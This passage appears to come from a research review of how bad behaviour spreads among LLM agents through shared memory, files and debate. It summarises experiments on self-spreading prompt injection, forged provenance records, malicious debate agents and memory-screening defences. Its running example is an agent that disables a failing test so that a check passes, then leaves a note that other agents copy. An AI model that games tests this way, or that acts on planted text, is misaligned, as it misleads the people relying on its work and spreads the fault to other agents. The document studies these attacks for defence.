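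When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, agents without the firewall carried out the unauthorized action in 93% of 30 artificial cases. Agents with the firewall never did, and the firewall allowed all 12 actions that the user had confirmed. In a larger test based on 3,680 web pages, a filter for suspicious prompts let through 61% of the unauthorized actions, while the firewall blocked all of them and allowed every confirmed action.

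The zeros are unsurprising because the malicious cases are by definition the ones without a recorded confirmation, and the firewall refuses every high-risk action that lacks one. The low number of legitimate actions it blocked is more informative, but that result depended on the system retrieving the right memory. In tests with 20 irrelevant memories added, 79% of confirmed actions succeeded when the system retrieved ten entries, and 99% when it retrieved twenty.

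Xu and colleagues also tested parts of the firewall separately:

- Readable notes about sources, with no enforcement, did not help. In the artificial cases, attack success was 97% with memories from Qwen2.5-3B and 100% with memories from Llama 3 8B, compared with 87% and 100% for ordinary summaries.
- Enforcement without reliable source records stopped every attack in those cases, but it also blocked every confirmed action.
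- Asking a model to work out the source from the text failed in both directions. A strict version blocked all legitimate actions, and a permissive one let through 98% of attacks.

Readable notes may have performed poorly partly because the test's web sandbox allowed actions by default without enforcement. The result does not show that models always ignore such notes.

All of these tests used single agents, and Xu and colleagues leave the transfer of authority between agents to future work. The rule would extend naturally to a team. If agent 2 summarized agent 1's advice, the summary would keep agent 1's rank, and the advice would gain no authority when agents 3 and 4 repeated it. But disabling a test is a file edit, which is routine for coding agents, so the firewall would have to require confirmation for every edit or treat test files as a special case. A rule that only a person may approve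 changes to tests would stop agent 1 too, without any record of who wrote the note.

### Tracing a claim from agent to agent

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a form of tracing in groups of agents. Their software intercepts each message, splits it into claims and compares them with a graph of earlier claims. The graph records where each claim came from and which others support or contradict it. The software passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones and returns contradictions to the sender for correction. Depending on the setting, it checks the remaining claims against outside evidence or forwards them tagged as uncertain.

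The researchers planted one false claim in groups of agents built with three popular frameworks. The fastest setting kept the claim out of the final result in 89% of runs, and the strictest did so in 94%. Asking each agent to review its own output worked in only 32%. The fastest setting used about 21,000 tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) per successful run and the strictest used 58,000, compared with 13,000 for self-review. Results varied between frameworks. The fastest setting protected only 58% of runs against one style of attack on LangGraph.

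Tracing and checking achieved almost nothing unless the software also acted on the results. When Xie and colleagues kept both but turned off blocking and correction, only 3% of runs avoided the false claim, about the same as with no defense, and the groups used nearly five times as many tokens. Blocking a claim until the sender corrects it is a form of quarantine, so quarantine may account for much of the benefit. The researchers didn't test the system with only the record of sources removed, so it isn't clear how much tracing itself contributed.

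This approach also works only if the claim being spread is false. Agent 1's statement that disabling the test makes the check pass is true, and a fact-checker would probably confirm it. But the instructions forbid disabling the test, so the software would have to compare the advice with the team's rules as well as with the facts.

### False, missing and misleading labels

Enforcement makes the records, rather than the model, the weak point. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmation records in one test, about 9% of attacks succeeded. When they marked 10% of risky actions as less risky than they were, about 11% of attacks succeeded. The firewall treats an unknown source as untrusted, so when 20% of the source information was missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81% of confirmed actions went through.

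Cryptographic signatures would make forgery much harder. In A2A, the sender's identity is sent outside the message, so nothing links a claim in the text, such as Han's forged line, to the actual sender. A signature could provide that link but would prove only who sent the message.

The label "Written by an AI" is also a poor guide to quality. In a team of six agents, nearly every note would carry it, so it couldn't help agent 2 separate good advice from bad. If agent 2 discounted all such notes, it would lose the useful ones too. A label that describes reliability could be more useful, as it was in Banerjee and Moghaddas's forecast experiment. But the researchers assigned the reliability in that experiment, whereas an operator would have to measure it.

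A label can even make readers more trusting. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people to judge comments, some of which contained fallacies. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified the source label, average trust ratings were 3.69 for comments labeled as human, 2.88 for those labeled as AI and 2.71 for those with no label. The human label raised trust significantly. The AI label made no significant difference, so there was no sign that it made people more careful.

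Language models seem to react much less to this kind of label. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much models agreed with the same statements under different attributions. Mistral's agreement was 0.85% lower when the label named a language model as the author than when there was no label, and DeepSeek Reasoner's was 0.53% lower. OpenAI's o3-mini instead agreed least when no source was given. Effects this small are unlikely to matter in practice, although the models were judging statements, not deciding whether to follow a colleague's advice.

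Labels used to vouch for a text are probably riskier, as with the lists of supposed carriers that built up in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains. A label such as "reviewed by the team" could make bad advice more persuasive if agents could write it themselves. The platform should add it only after recording an actual review.

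## Experiments with screening and quarantine of shared memory

A label such as "reviewed by the team" is useful only if something checks the entry before other agents rely on it. The check can come at any stage in the entry's life. Agent 1's note about the failing test could be checked at these stages:

| Stage | What happens to the note | What a gate could do |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Agent 1 saves its advice | Refuse the entry, rewrite it or hold it for review |
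| Consolidate | The system merges the note with others or condenses it into a general lesson | Keep the lesson out of trusted memory until it passes a check |
| Retrieve | The system loads the entry into agent 2's context | Withhold it, or limit what agent 2 may do after reading it |
| Act | Agent 2 disables a test | Refuse the action or ask a person |
| Share | Agent 2 adds a note or hands over a file | Scan the file before anyone else opens it |

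Checking each entry when it is written to shared memory takes little compute because the check runs only once per entry, but nobody knows at that point what the entry will lead to. Checking agents' actions instead makes it possible to judge the harmful act directly, but the check has to run for every action by every agent.

### Contamination that nobody intended

Shared memory can cause errors even if every entry was correct when the agent wrote it. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve several users from one memory. In their opening example, a user asks for a count of last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and stores the explanation. Another user then asks the same question, meaning the calendar year. The agent applies the stored meaning and answers 2, when the right answer is 0.

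The researchers wrote 34 conventions of this kind, such as a rounding rule or a way of counting patients. They paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, could complete when its memory was clean. They tested a sanitizer, a language model that rewrites each interaction before the system stores it. It removes preferences specific to one user and keeps the reusable content. If it can't separate the two, it stores nothing. The table shows how often the stored convention spoiled the later task.

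| Dataset | What the agent stores | No cleaning | With the sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack (simulated workplace chat) | Conversations | 57% | 6% |
| eICU (hospital records) | Past questions with solution code | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III (hospital records) | Past questions with solution code | 60% | 41% |

The sanitizer did worse on the hospital records because it cleaned the text but not the code. A rounding rule could be removed from a task's description but remain as a function call in the stored solution, which the agent then copied. The rate for conventions about data handling, such as rounding, fell from 67% to 7% on eICU but only from 69% to 47% on MIMIC-III. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to MIMIC-III's more complicated database, which gave the agent more reason to copy old code. The rate for conventions about the whole workflow barely fell on MIMIC-III (44% to 41%),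 because no single line of the program contained them.

Users would have had trouble noticing many of these errors. On eICU, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers, not crashes or blanks.

The rates of 57–71% are closer to the probability that an agent adopts a convention than to the rate at which shared memory goes wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and chose related tasks. They also count only harmful reuse, so they don't measure how much useful memory the sanitizer removed.

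In the six-agent example, a sanitizer could delete agent 1's note and leave the disabled test in the repository, where agent 3 might copy it. Yang and colleagues suggest having agents write fresh solutions from a cleaned description instead of reusing stored code. That would probably help, but one of the main reasons to keep old solutions is to avoid repeating work.

### Planted text that travels in files

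Behavior can still spread between agents with private memories if people exchange files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested this with 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, in which each person had a personal assistant that ran in OpenClaw and kept its own memory file. Over 10 to 20 time steps, the people asked their assistants to do ordinary tasks, such as reading a report or drafting a handover. The researchers planted text in one file and recorded how far it spread as it passed from files into the assistants' memories and then into new files. In the main experiments, affected assistants also sent their new files through an outside service run by the attacker, which restored a clean copy of the planted text.

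| Model | Runs in which the first file affected an assistant | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Average share of assistants affected | Chance that a reader of an affected file adopted the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 24% | 38% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 44% | 47% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 61% | 85% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 76% | 98% | 100% |

The planted text made its first hop easily with every model, but the chain lasted longer with some models than with others. The researchers explain the difference by separating encounters from conversions. An encounter occurs when an unaffected assistant opens a file containing the planted text, which happened in 18–55% of reads, depending on the model. A conversion occurs when the assistant then adopts the text, which happened in 69–100% of encounters. The encounter rate therefore limited spread more than the conversion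 rate did.

However, the two quantities are not independent. Affected assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6 put the planted content into their new files about half as often as those on the other two models, so their groups had fewer dangerous files. A low encounter rate therefore partly reflects how often the models reproduce planted content, not just who shares files with whom.

Blocking connections to unknown outside services would stop the main version of the attack. A version that doesn't use such a service still spread in tests on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The planted text affected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, reached a second hop in 30% and a third in 12%. It spread less than in the main version, mainly because assistants left it out when they wrote new files; rewording mattered less. The two versions were tested with different models and different amounts of tuning, so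 the gap between them is only a rough guide to what such a block would achieve.

The researchers also ran three groups of 30 assistants for up to 60 time steps, with three planted files in each group. The text reached 60–80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% with Kimi K2.6 and 90–100% with the other two models. Some chains were eight hops long. Each model ran only once per group, so these ranges are rough.

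A few files caused most of the cases in these larger runs. In one run with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a single file caused 22 of the 30 cases, directly or through other assistants. The three assistants that spread the text most were each the most widely read in their run. This supports screening the most widely read files first.

Nobody has tested that policy yet, and the published figures probably overstate how well it would work. They rank the assistants after the outbreak, while an operator would have to guess beforehand which ones would spread the behavior most, based on how widely each is read. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the top 20% of affected assistants caused only 49% of transmissions, compared with 69% across all four models.

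### Screening what an agent writes to memory

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also tested a check at the write stage. An off-the-shelf classifier checked the contents of an assistant's memory for signs of prompt injection. It flagged all 104 affected memories and none of 104 ordinary ones.

This was an easy test, because the ordinary memories contained facts and no instructions. When the researchers added 24 memories with legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering, the classifier flagged all of them. They then changed the question to whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. False alarms fell to 4 of 24, and the classifier still caught every memory affected by the main attack. The remaining false alarms involved data-handling chores, such as archiving chat logs every week, which look a lot like instructions to leak data.

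With the original question, the classifier missed four of five memories that contained a planted false belief but no instruction. Such a belief can still mislead the assistant that holds it, but it should spread much less without instructions to pass it on. The test used recorded memories rather than a running group of assistants, and nobody had tuned the attack to evade the classifier. The detection rate would probably fall against an attacker who did, since adaptive attacks have defeated other defenses that looked nearly perfect at first.

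The better question suits a personal assistant, which has one user. In a team's notes file, nearly every entry comes from someone other than the user of the agent reading it, so the classifier would either flag most of the file or need a different question.

### Candidate memory and trusted memory

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, put a stricter gate between writing and automatic loading to counter an attack they had demonstrated on three open-source agent frameworks. One message from an ordinary account spread through chains of three agents without further human involvement, because the frameworks reread certain task files on a schedule.

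Ordinary permissions were a poor defense. When Zha and Wang turned off messaging, the planted text could not spread but stayed in the agent's files. When they turned off file writing, it could not persist but could still spread. Only a setting that blocked both stopped the attack completely, but that setting also prevented normal work.

Their defense divides memory into two stores. Agents can write freely to a candidate store, which the system never loads automatically. A program moves an entry into trusted memory only if the entry meets all of these conditions:

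- it fits a fixed format
- it comes from a permitted source
- it applies only within a permitted scope, such as one user
- it claims no more authority than the rules allow
- it expires within a set time

This is called typed memory promotion, because each trusted entry must have a recognized type. The model can propose an entry but can't approve it. Commands, permission changes and free-form instructions for the future don't fit the format, so they stay in the candidate store.

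Other files go through a re-entry check. The system marks a file as tainted if its contents came from outside or from an agent that had read untrusted text. It keeps tainted files out of the context of any agent that can take high-risk actions, such as sending messages or running commands. Ordinary programs can still process these files, for example to check their formatting, as long as they return only a short result such as an error code.

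An agent sometimes has to read outside text, such as an email it must answer. After reading it, the agent can still summarize and analyze, but it needs approval for high-risk actions until the system resets its context or an outside check clears it. The files that define the agent's identity and policies can't change while it runs.

Zha and Wang prove that planted text can't be saved, reloaded and acted on under these rules. The proof assumes that the system intercepts every relevant read and action and never loses a label. It is useful for showing that the rules leave no obvious route open, but meeting those assumptions is the hard part in practice.

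The experimental evidence is much more limited. On one framework, the defense blocked all the demonstrated attacks, reportedly "without disrupting legitimate agent workflows". Zha and Wang do not give a false-alarm rate, a count of completed tasks or a measurement of the delay. They accept that agents lose some free-form memory and regard this as a deliberate trade-off.

The loss could be severe for the six coding agents. A typed entry could hold a server's address, but probably not advice like "the parser fails on empty files, so test those first", which is what makes a notes file worth reading. Zha and Wang also count messages from other agents as untrusted, so an agent that read one would need approval before it could reply or edit shared files, and the team would spend much of its time waiting.

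The taint rules were also designed for text that an attacker supplies. If agent 1 had read only trusted files before it disabled the test, its note would not be tainted. The promotion gate would still hold the note back because the note is a free-form instruction, but the disabled test would go into the repository as ordinary code.

Researchers haven't settled which files need the strictest checks. In *Mind Viruses*, planted text spread best from the system-prompt file. Zha and Wang instead found that agents complied more when the software loaded a file into the user's part of the context, although they give no rates. In both studies, the dangerous files were ones the software loaded automatically, so those seem the best files to start with.

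### Discarding and summarizing old memories

Many memory systems delete or condense old entries to save space. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also removes planted text. Its agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, encountered the text on web pages and later worked through 20 rounds of unrelated tasks.

Some agents kept only a window of their most recent text and dropped the oldest. Ordinary planted text disappeared once the window filled up, but text that the researchers designed to make the agent keep renewing it was still present in every round.

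Other agents used a database of 3,000 entries and retrieved the most relevant ones for each task. About 240 copies of the planted text accumulated there. When an agent retrieved 50 entries for a new task, around 23 were malicious, even though the task was unrelated to the original page. The researchers had exposed these agents to the planted text in 300 rounds of tasks, probably far more than an agent would encounter by chance.

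Condensing the memories helped much more than discarding old ones. Agents that stored their raw history carried out the unauthorized action in about 77% of later rounds. The rate was about 12% for agents that stored written reflections on their work, and between 3% and 15% for agents that stored refined lessons.

*Zombie Agents* concludes that this reduction is not a valid defense. That is fair where a single successful attack is enough, as with a stolen password. It seems too harsh for spread between agents, because a fivefold drop in adoption would cut the reproduction number fivefold. But the experiments tested single agents, so they don't show whether an affected agent's output would have affected another.

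Summarizing is also less likely to remove agent 1's note than to remove a long planted text, because summaries are meant to keep what worked, and disabling the test worked. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a condensed entry can also lose the record of its source and gain authority.

Three prompt-based defenses, including spotlighting, left the attack's success rate above 60%. In the spotlighting test, the marks enclosed the current web page but not the entries retrieved from memory. Planted text retrieved from memory was therefore unmarked, which explains part of the failure. Operators who use spotlighting should mark retrieved memories too.

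Waiting for a bad entry to disappear does not seem to work either. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants that had saved the planted text still had it in nearly every check up to 15 time steps later.

### Diagnosing and cleaning affected agents

If bad text gets past the earlier checks, an operator can try to find the affected agents and remove the text from them. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of doing this in groups of 128 agents. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that handles images and text, and talked in random pairs for 64 rounds. In each pair, one agent picked an image from its album of ten to discuss, and its partner kept a copy. The attacker's image made agents pick it repeatedly and produce harmful output.

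Cowpox, an earlier defense, counters the harmful image by spreading a "cure", another image that agents are more likely to pick. According to Ma and colleagues, this suppresses the harmful image without removing it, and agents keep picking the cure, so their conversations become alike.

Their own method, Foresight-Guided Local Purification, has each agent test itself before it talks to anyone:

1. The agent simulates conversations between several personas, using its own album.
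2. If the personas keep choosing the same image and giving similar replies, the system treats the agent as affected.
3. If the agent's behavior has just changed sharply, the system deletes the newest image and the latest exchange. Otherwise, it splits the album in half, tests each half and repeats this on any half that looks affected, until it can delete a group of three images or fewer.

The share of agents affected at least once often approached 100%, both without a defense and with Cowpox. With the new method, it never exceeded 5.47%, or seven agents. In detection tests on two versions of the attack, the method identified 96% and 92% of affected agents and wrongly flagged 6.7% of clean ones. At that rate, checking 128 clean agents would produce eight or nine false alarms. The variety of images that agents chose stayed close to that of an unattacked group, so the deletions seemed to do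 little harm.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cowpox, which works by curing agents after they are affected. An agent counts as affected even if Cowpox cures it quickly. The new method also needs several simulated conversations before each real one, which would take a lot of compute with larger models.

More importantly, the method looks for a symptom of this particular attack, in which an agent whose album contains the harmful image becomes repetitive whatever the topic. By contrast, agent 2 would behave normally after reading agent 1's note until it met a failing test. A similar self-test for coding agents would have to include a simulated task with a faulty test, so the operator would need to know what behavior to look for.

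### Why a partial clean-up can be undone

Ma and colleagues also give a formula that shows what happens when a clean-up misses some agents. Let p be the share of agents affected, a the chance that an affected agent passes the image to an unaffected partner, and c the chance that an affected agent recovers in a given round. Then, on average,

share affected in the next round = p + ½ap(1 − p) − cp

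The ½ appears because only one agent in each pair passes on an image. When few agents are affected, their share grows if a is more than twice c. The growth slows as unaffected agents become scarce, and the share settles at 1 − 2c/a.

Suppose a is 0.8 and c is 0.1, so 75% of a large group ends up affected. If an operator then resets 95% of the affected agents at once, about 4% of the group remains affected. According to the formula, more than half of the group is affected again 13 rounds later. Resetting 99% instead would delay this by only about six rounds. In a small group, the last one or two affected agents might by chance recover before they pass anything on.

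The clean-up fails because it lowers p but leaves a and c unchanged. For the clean-up to last, the operator also has to bring a below twice c, which here means cutting a from 0.8 to under 0.2. Screening new entries could do this, so the screen should be in place before the clean-up begins.

The formula tracks only agents, but a file can restart the spread even when no agent is affected. In one run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an assistant read a planted file without adopting its text. The file stayed in circulation, and three other assistants read it and adopted the text. Those three and the assistants affected after them made up 25 of the run's 28 cases. The researchers argue that an assistant with a freshly reset memory could catch the text again in the same way, but they did not test resets. In *Zombie Agents*, the source was a web page outside the operator's control, so an agent could pick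 up the text again on its next visit.

To clean up, the operator would also have to find what agents had produced from the original entry, such as the line that agent 2 added. That would require a record of what each agent had read before it wrote. The operator would still have to find the disabled tests in the repository and turn them back on.

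## Experiments with groups of mixed models

Separate contexts, labels and quarantine all act on the text that passes between agents. Mixing model families instead changes which models receive that text.

The argument for mixing models is that a text that persuades one model family may fail on another. Most of the planted texts in *Mind Viruses*, for example, were tuned on two models, and the planted texts often did worse on other models. In Vaid's experiments, models differed sharply in how readily they copied a teammate's cheat.

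The argument against mixing is that developers train their models on overlapping text, so different families may share weaknesses. Bad advice can also enter a mixed group through its most susceptible member. If three of the six coding agents follow such advice readily, agent 1's note has to reach only one of them for a second agent to endorse it in the shared file.

The experiments so far give some support for adding a capable model from another family, but very little for the idea that a difference between families is enough by itself to stop behavior from spreading.

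### Three effects that look alike

Suppose the operator moves three of the six agents from model A to model B, and bad advice then spreads less. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Lower cross-family adoption: agents follow advice from their own family more readily than advice from another.
- Fewer susceptible agents: model B resists bad advice from anyone, and fewer agents now run on model A.
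- Averaging: agents take in the views of several colleagues whose leanings partly cancel out.

Each explanation would call for a different response. If agents are less likely to adopt behavior from another model family, that is a reason to keep the mix. If model B is more resistant, moving all six agents to it would work better. If the effect comes from averaging different leanings, a second family may not be necessary, since agents on one model can have different leanings if their instructions differ.

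An operator who watches only the mixed group can't tell the first two apart. The table gives illustrative adoption probabilities for two cases.

| Case | A reads A's note | A reads B's note | B reads A's note | B reads B's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reader's model matters | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Adoption is lower across families | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

In an evenly mixed group, both cases give an average adoption probability of 40% and the same R0. But a group made up entirely of model B would adopt bad advice 20% of the time in one case and 60% in the other. To find out which case applies, an experiment has to give each model family notes from both families.

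Published results rarely let us compare how readily a model adopts behavior from its own family and from other families. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the model most likely to continue a Qwen model's harmful work was another Qwen model. This could mean that models adopt behavior less readily from other families, but the second Qwen model also did harm most often when it received the harmful request directly, so it may just be more compliant. Hu and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the same cheating source, which compares two readers but doesn't vary the source.

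### A malicious agent in a debate

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a mixed group under attack. Three agents answered a question separately, read each other's answers and revised their own, for five rounds in all. In some groups, one agent had instructions to defend a preselected wrong answer with brief, plausible reasoning.

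The researchers compared three kinds of group. The first had three honest agents on the same model. The second had two honest agents and a malicious one, also on the same model. The third was like the second, except that one honest agent ran on gpt-oss-120b. For each group, the researchers took the questions that every honest agent had answered correctly at first and counted how often at least one of those agents ended with a wrong answer.

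| Honest agents' original model | Questions | No malicious agent | Malicious agent, one family | Malicious agent, mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | University-level science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

In the first row, the mixed group under attack lost fewer correct answers than a Llama group with no attacker, but this comparison may overstate the benefit of mixing. The mixed group's figure counts gpt-oss-120b as one of the two honest agents, so part of the drop could come from having one fewer Llama agent to mislead. The group with no attacker also had three honest agents that could go wrong instead of two, which raises its figure somewhat.

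The remaining Llama agent does seem to have benefited, though. If at least one of two Llama agents went wrong on 30.8% of questions, their average error rate must have been at least 15%. In the mixed group, the lone Llama agent went wrong on at most 6.1%. The two sets of questions differ slightly, but the gap is large.

The benefit may have come from adding a model from a different family or from adding one that was better at mathematics. Nilayam and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they did not test a stronger model from the same family, or one from another family that was no better at mathematics than Llama. In a separate comparison with no malicious agent, an honest gpt-oss-120b agent raised the Llama agents' own accuracy from 44% to 71% over the debate, but GPT-4.1 agents, which already answered 76% correctly, gained only about five points.

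### What a malicious newcomer costs

A newcomer from another model family can also be the attacker. Nilayam and colleagues tested this by replacing one member of an honest group with either an honest or a malicious agent from another family. They measured the rate of harmful revisions in the first round, meaning the share of changed answers that were wrong after the change. The replacement cost is the difference in this rate between groups with a malicious newcomer and groups with an honest one.

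| Original group | No newcomer | Honest newcomer | Malicious newcomer | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 89.1% | 35.2% | 90.0% | 54.8 points |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 73.6% | 58.8% | 75.7% | 16.9 points |
| A 1B Llama model, school arithmetic | 84.0% | 74.9% | 86.8% | 11.9 points |

The newcomer ran on gpt-oss-120b in the mathematics tests and on a small Gemma model in the arithmetic test. Most of the harm from each replacement comes from losing the help an honest newcomer would have given. The researchers calculate from these figures that a newcomer reduces harmful revisions on average unless its chance of being malicious exceeds 98%, 88% and 77% respectively.

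Those thresholds are too generous, because the harmful-revision rate doesn't measure how often agents change their answers. The Llama agents changed 12% of their answers with no newcomer and 44% with a malicious one. Nearly all the changes were harmful in both cases, so the rate was almost the same, although the malicious newcomer led to much more damage. The agents' final accuracy was 42% with no newcomer, 71% with an honest one and 22% with a malicious one. Repeating the calculation with final accuracy gives thresholds of about 59% for the Llama group, 96% for GPT-4.1 and 34% for the small models.

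An operator that chooses its own models should be well below even the lowest of these. The risk is greater for a team that accepts outside agents, or text from a tool that another company runs.

### Whether agents distrust another family

Comparing the two sets of debates gives a rough check of whether agents adopt wrong answers less often from a different model family. The Llama agents switched to a wrong answer in about 40% of their first revisions when the malicious agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, and in about 34% when it ran on their own model. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 14% and 15%. These results show no sign that either model was harder to mislead when the malicious agent ran on a different model. However, small differences mean little, because the two experiments selected their cases differently and gpt-oss-120b may argue better than Llama.

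The quality of the malicious agent's argument didn't seem to matter much either. Nilayam and colleagues varied it in groups of GPT-4.1 agents, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate invented derivation, with 100 questions for each version. The honest agents lost 7.5%, 5.4%, 5.8% and 10.0% of their correct answers, with no clear trend. There is more reason to expect a text to fail on a second model family if somebody tuned it to exploit the first than if agents are responding to the mere presence of a confident colleague. Agent 1's note about the failing test is also plain advice, not tuned to any model.

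Debates about mathematics favor an honest newcomer because it can show the others a correct solution that they can check. In the failing-test example, no honest solution passes the test, so an honest agent on another model can at best report the fault in the shared file. This report gives the next agent an alternative to copying the shortcut. Cheating in Hu and colleagues' chains was also more persistent on hard problems, where honest solutions are scarcer.

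### Preferences passed between evaluators

*Contagion Networks* looked for something subtler than a malicious agent, the influence of agents that judge each other's work. Each of three agents kept a set of weights over five ways of answering, such as working step by step or citing evidence. In each round, an agent wrote two answers in ways drawn according to its weights, and another agent picked the better one. The software then raised the weight of the winning approach by 8% and lowered that of the losing one by 4%. After 20 rounds, the contagion coefficient was

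coefficient = distance between the old and new weights ÷ length of the old weights

A coefficient of 0 means that the weights did not move. The formula does not measure direction, so an agent that moved away from its evaluator's preferences could score as high as one that moved toward them.

In a group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the coefficients ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. Among three DeepSeek agents with different instructions, they ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Most of the measured movement could be random drift, because evaluators that chose by flipping a coin averaged 0.169, compared with 0.149 for the mixed group. The mixed group's lower range may therefore not reflect less adoption across model families. An earlier paper by the same author reported 0.85–1.3 for GPT-4o evaluating DeepSeek, a pair that scored 0.13 here.

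The coin flips also weaken the paper's evidence that a mix of families is more prone to cascades than a single family. The comparison was also uneven, because the single family stayed below the threshold in a chain, where each agent influences only the next, while the figure for the mix assumes that every agent influences every other. Under that assumption, the DeepSeek group had a higher eigenvalue (1.39) than the mix (1.30).

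The threshold is also too easy to exceed. The matrix gives each agent an influence of 1 on itself, so any influence that circulates through the whole group pushes the largest eigenvalue above 1. The paper acknowledges this and recommends subtracting the self-influence in future work. That would reduce the largest eigenvalue to 0.39 for the DeepSeek group and 0.30 for the mix, both far below the usual epidemic threshold.

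### One evaluator or three

The paper's most useful result for a designer is that the coefficient fell by 68.9% on average over four runs when three evaluators decided by majority vote instead of one deciding alone. In one run, it fell from 0.264 with one evaluator to 0.121 with two and 0.073 with three. All the evaluators were DeepSeek agents with different instructions, so the result is not evidence for mixing model families.

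*Contagion Networks* credits averaging rather than diversity, because the evaluators' preferences were nearly identical. The cosine similarity between their preference weights was 0.97–0.99, where 1 means that the weights have the same proportions. It was also about 0.97 across GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude. The paper concludes that preferences differed too little, even between these model families, for diversity to help.

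That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the DeepSeek agents spread their weights fairly evenly over the five approaches, and any two such sets of weights will look similar by this measure. With weights as even as the published ones, agents with unrelated preferences would still have scored above 0.9.

A vote also can't average away random choices, because the majority of three coin flips is as random as a single flip. But it can cancel opposite leanings. One evaluator was instructed to prefer structured answers, one was instructed to prefer evidence, and one had neutral instructions. Differences between the evaluators may therefore have helped after all, but those differences came from the instructions.

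*The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) audits the network claim from *Contagion Networks*, also by Liu. It requires every claim of influence to compare connected agents with isolated ones. It lists the network claim as unverified because connecting the agents did not measurably increase the effect.

Liu also ran new tests, each on a single model, using a ratio that equals 1 when connected agents drift no further than an isolated group. When agents had identical instructions and only text, the ratio was 1.00 and 1.03 for two DeepSeek groups and 1.02 for GPT-4o mini. It fell to 0.88 when five DeepSeek agents had different personas, which Liu interprets as convergence. But in these tests the software periodically blended 30% of the group's average into each agent's recorded output. This pulls different agents together by construction, even though the agents did not persuade each other.

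A simulation is the audit's best example of why such checks matter. Groups that worked with images appeared to amplify one another, with a ratio of 1.40, but the ratio fell to 0.87 when Liu turned off code that added a shift to the image results.

Only modest evidence remains from the two papers. In four runs, three DeepSeek evaluators with different instructions moved another agent's weights less than a single evaluator did. The audit doesn't retest this result, and no independent researchers appear to have checked it. Neither paper shows that preferences pass more or less easily between model families than within one.

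### Errors that families share

Averaging helps only if the agents tend to err on different cases. Suppose three evaluators each approve bad advice in 10% of cases. A majority approves it in 2.8% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 10%, the same as a single evaluator, if they all err on the same cases.

Models from different developers fall somewhere between these extremes. The 60% agreement on wrong answers that *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Random choice would have given 33%. On a second leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

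On the first leaderboard, two models from the same developer agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different developers. Accuracy had a much larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average models. An operator who picks the strongest model from each of two developers may therefore get less variety than expected.

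Models with different names and developers can also give the same wrong answers. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with fewer than 1% if the choices had been independent. Similarly, when several different models check a note, a note that gets past one model may well get past the rest.

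Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more often than that, and 1 means they always agree. The researchers found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

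An operator using quarantine might have one model family screen what another writes. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). A screening model from another family is probably still better than a copy of the writer, but it would make sense to choose one whose measured mistakes differ from the writer's.

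Both studies may overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent models would agree more often than random choice predicts. If an answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will appear to share errors. The studies also predate current models. More recent evidence is mixed. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, three model families reacted almost identically to one fake headline and quite differently to another.

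Models can make the same error without copying it from each other, but a shared weakness may still help a behavior spread, because a model that already tends to take a shortcut will probably copy it more readily from another agent.

### Following a behavior through a mixed group

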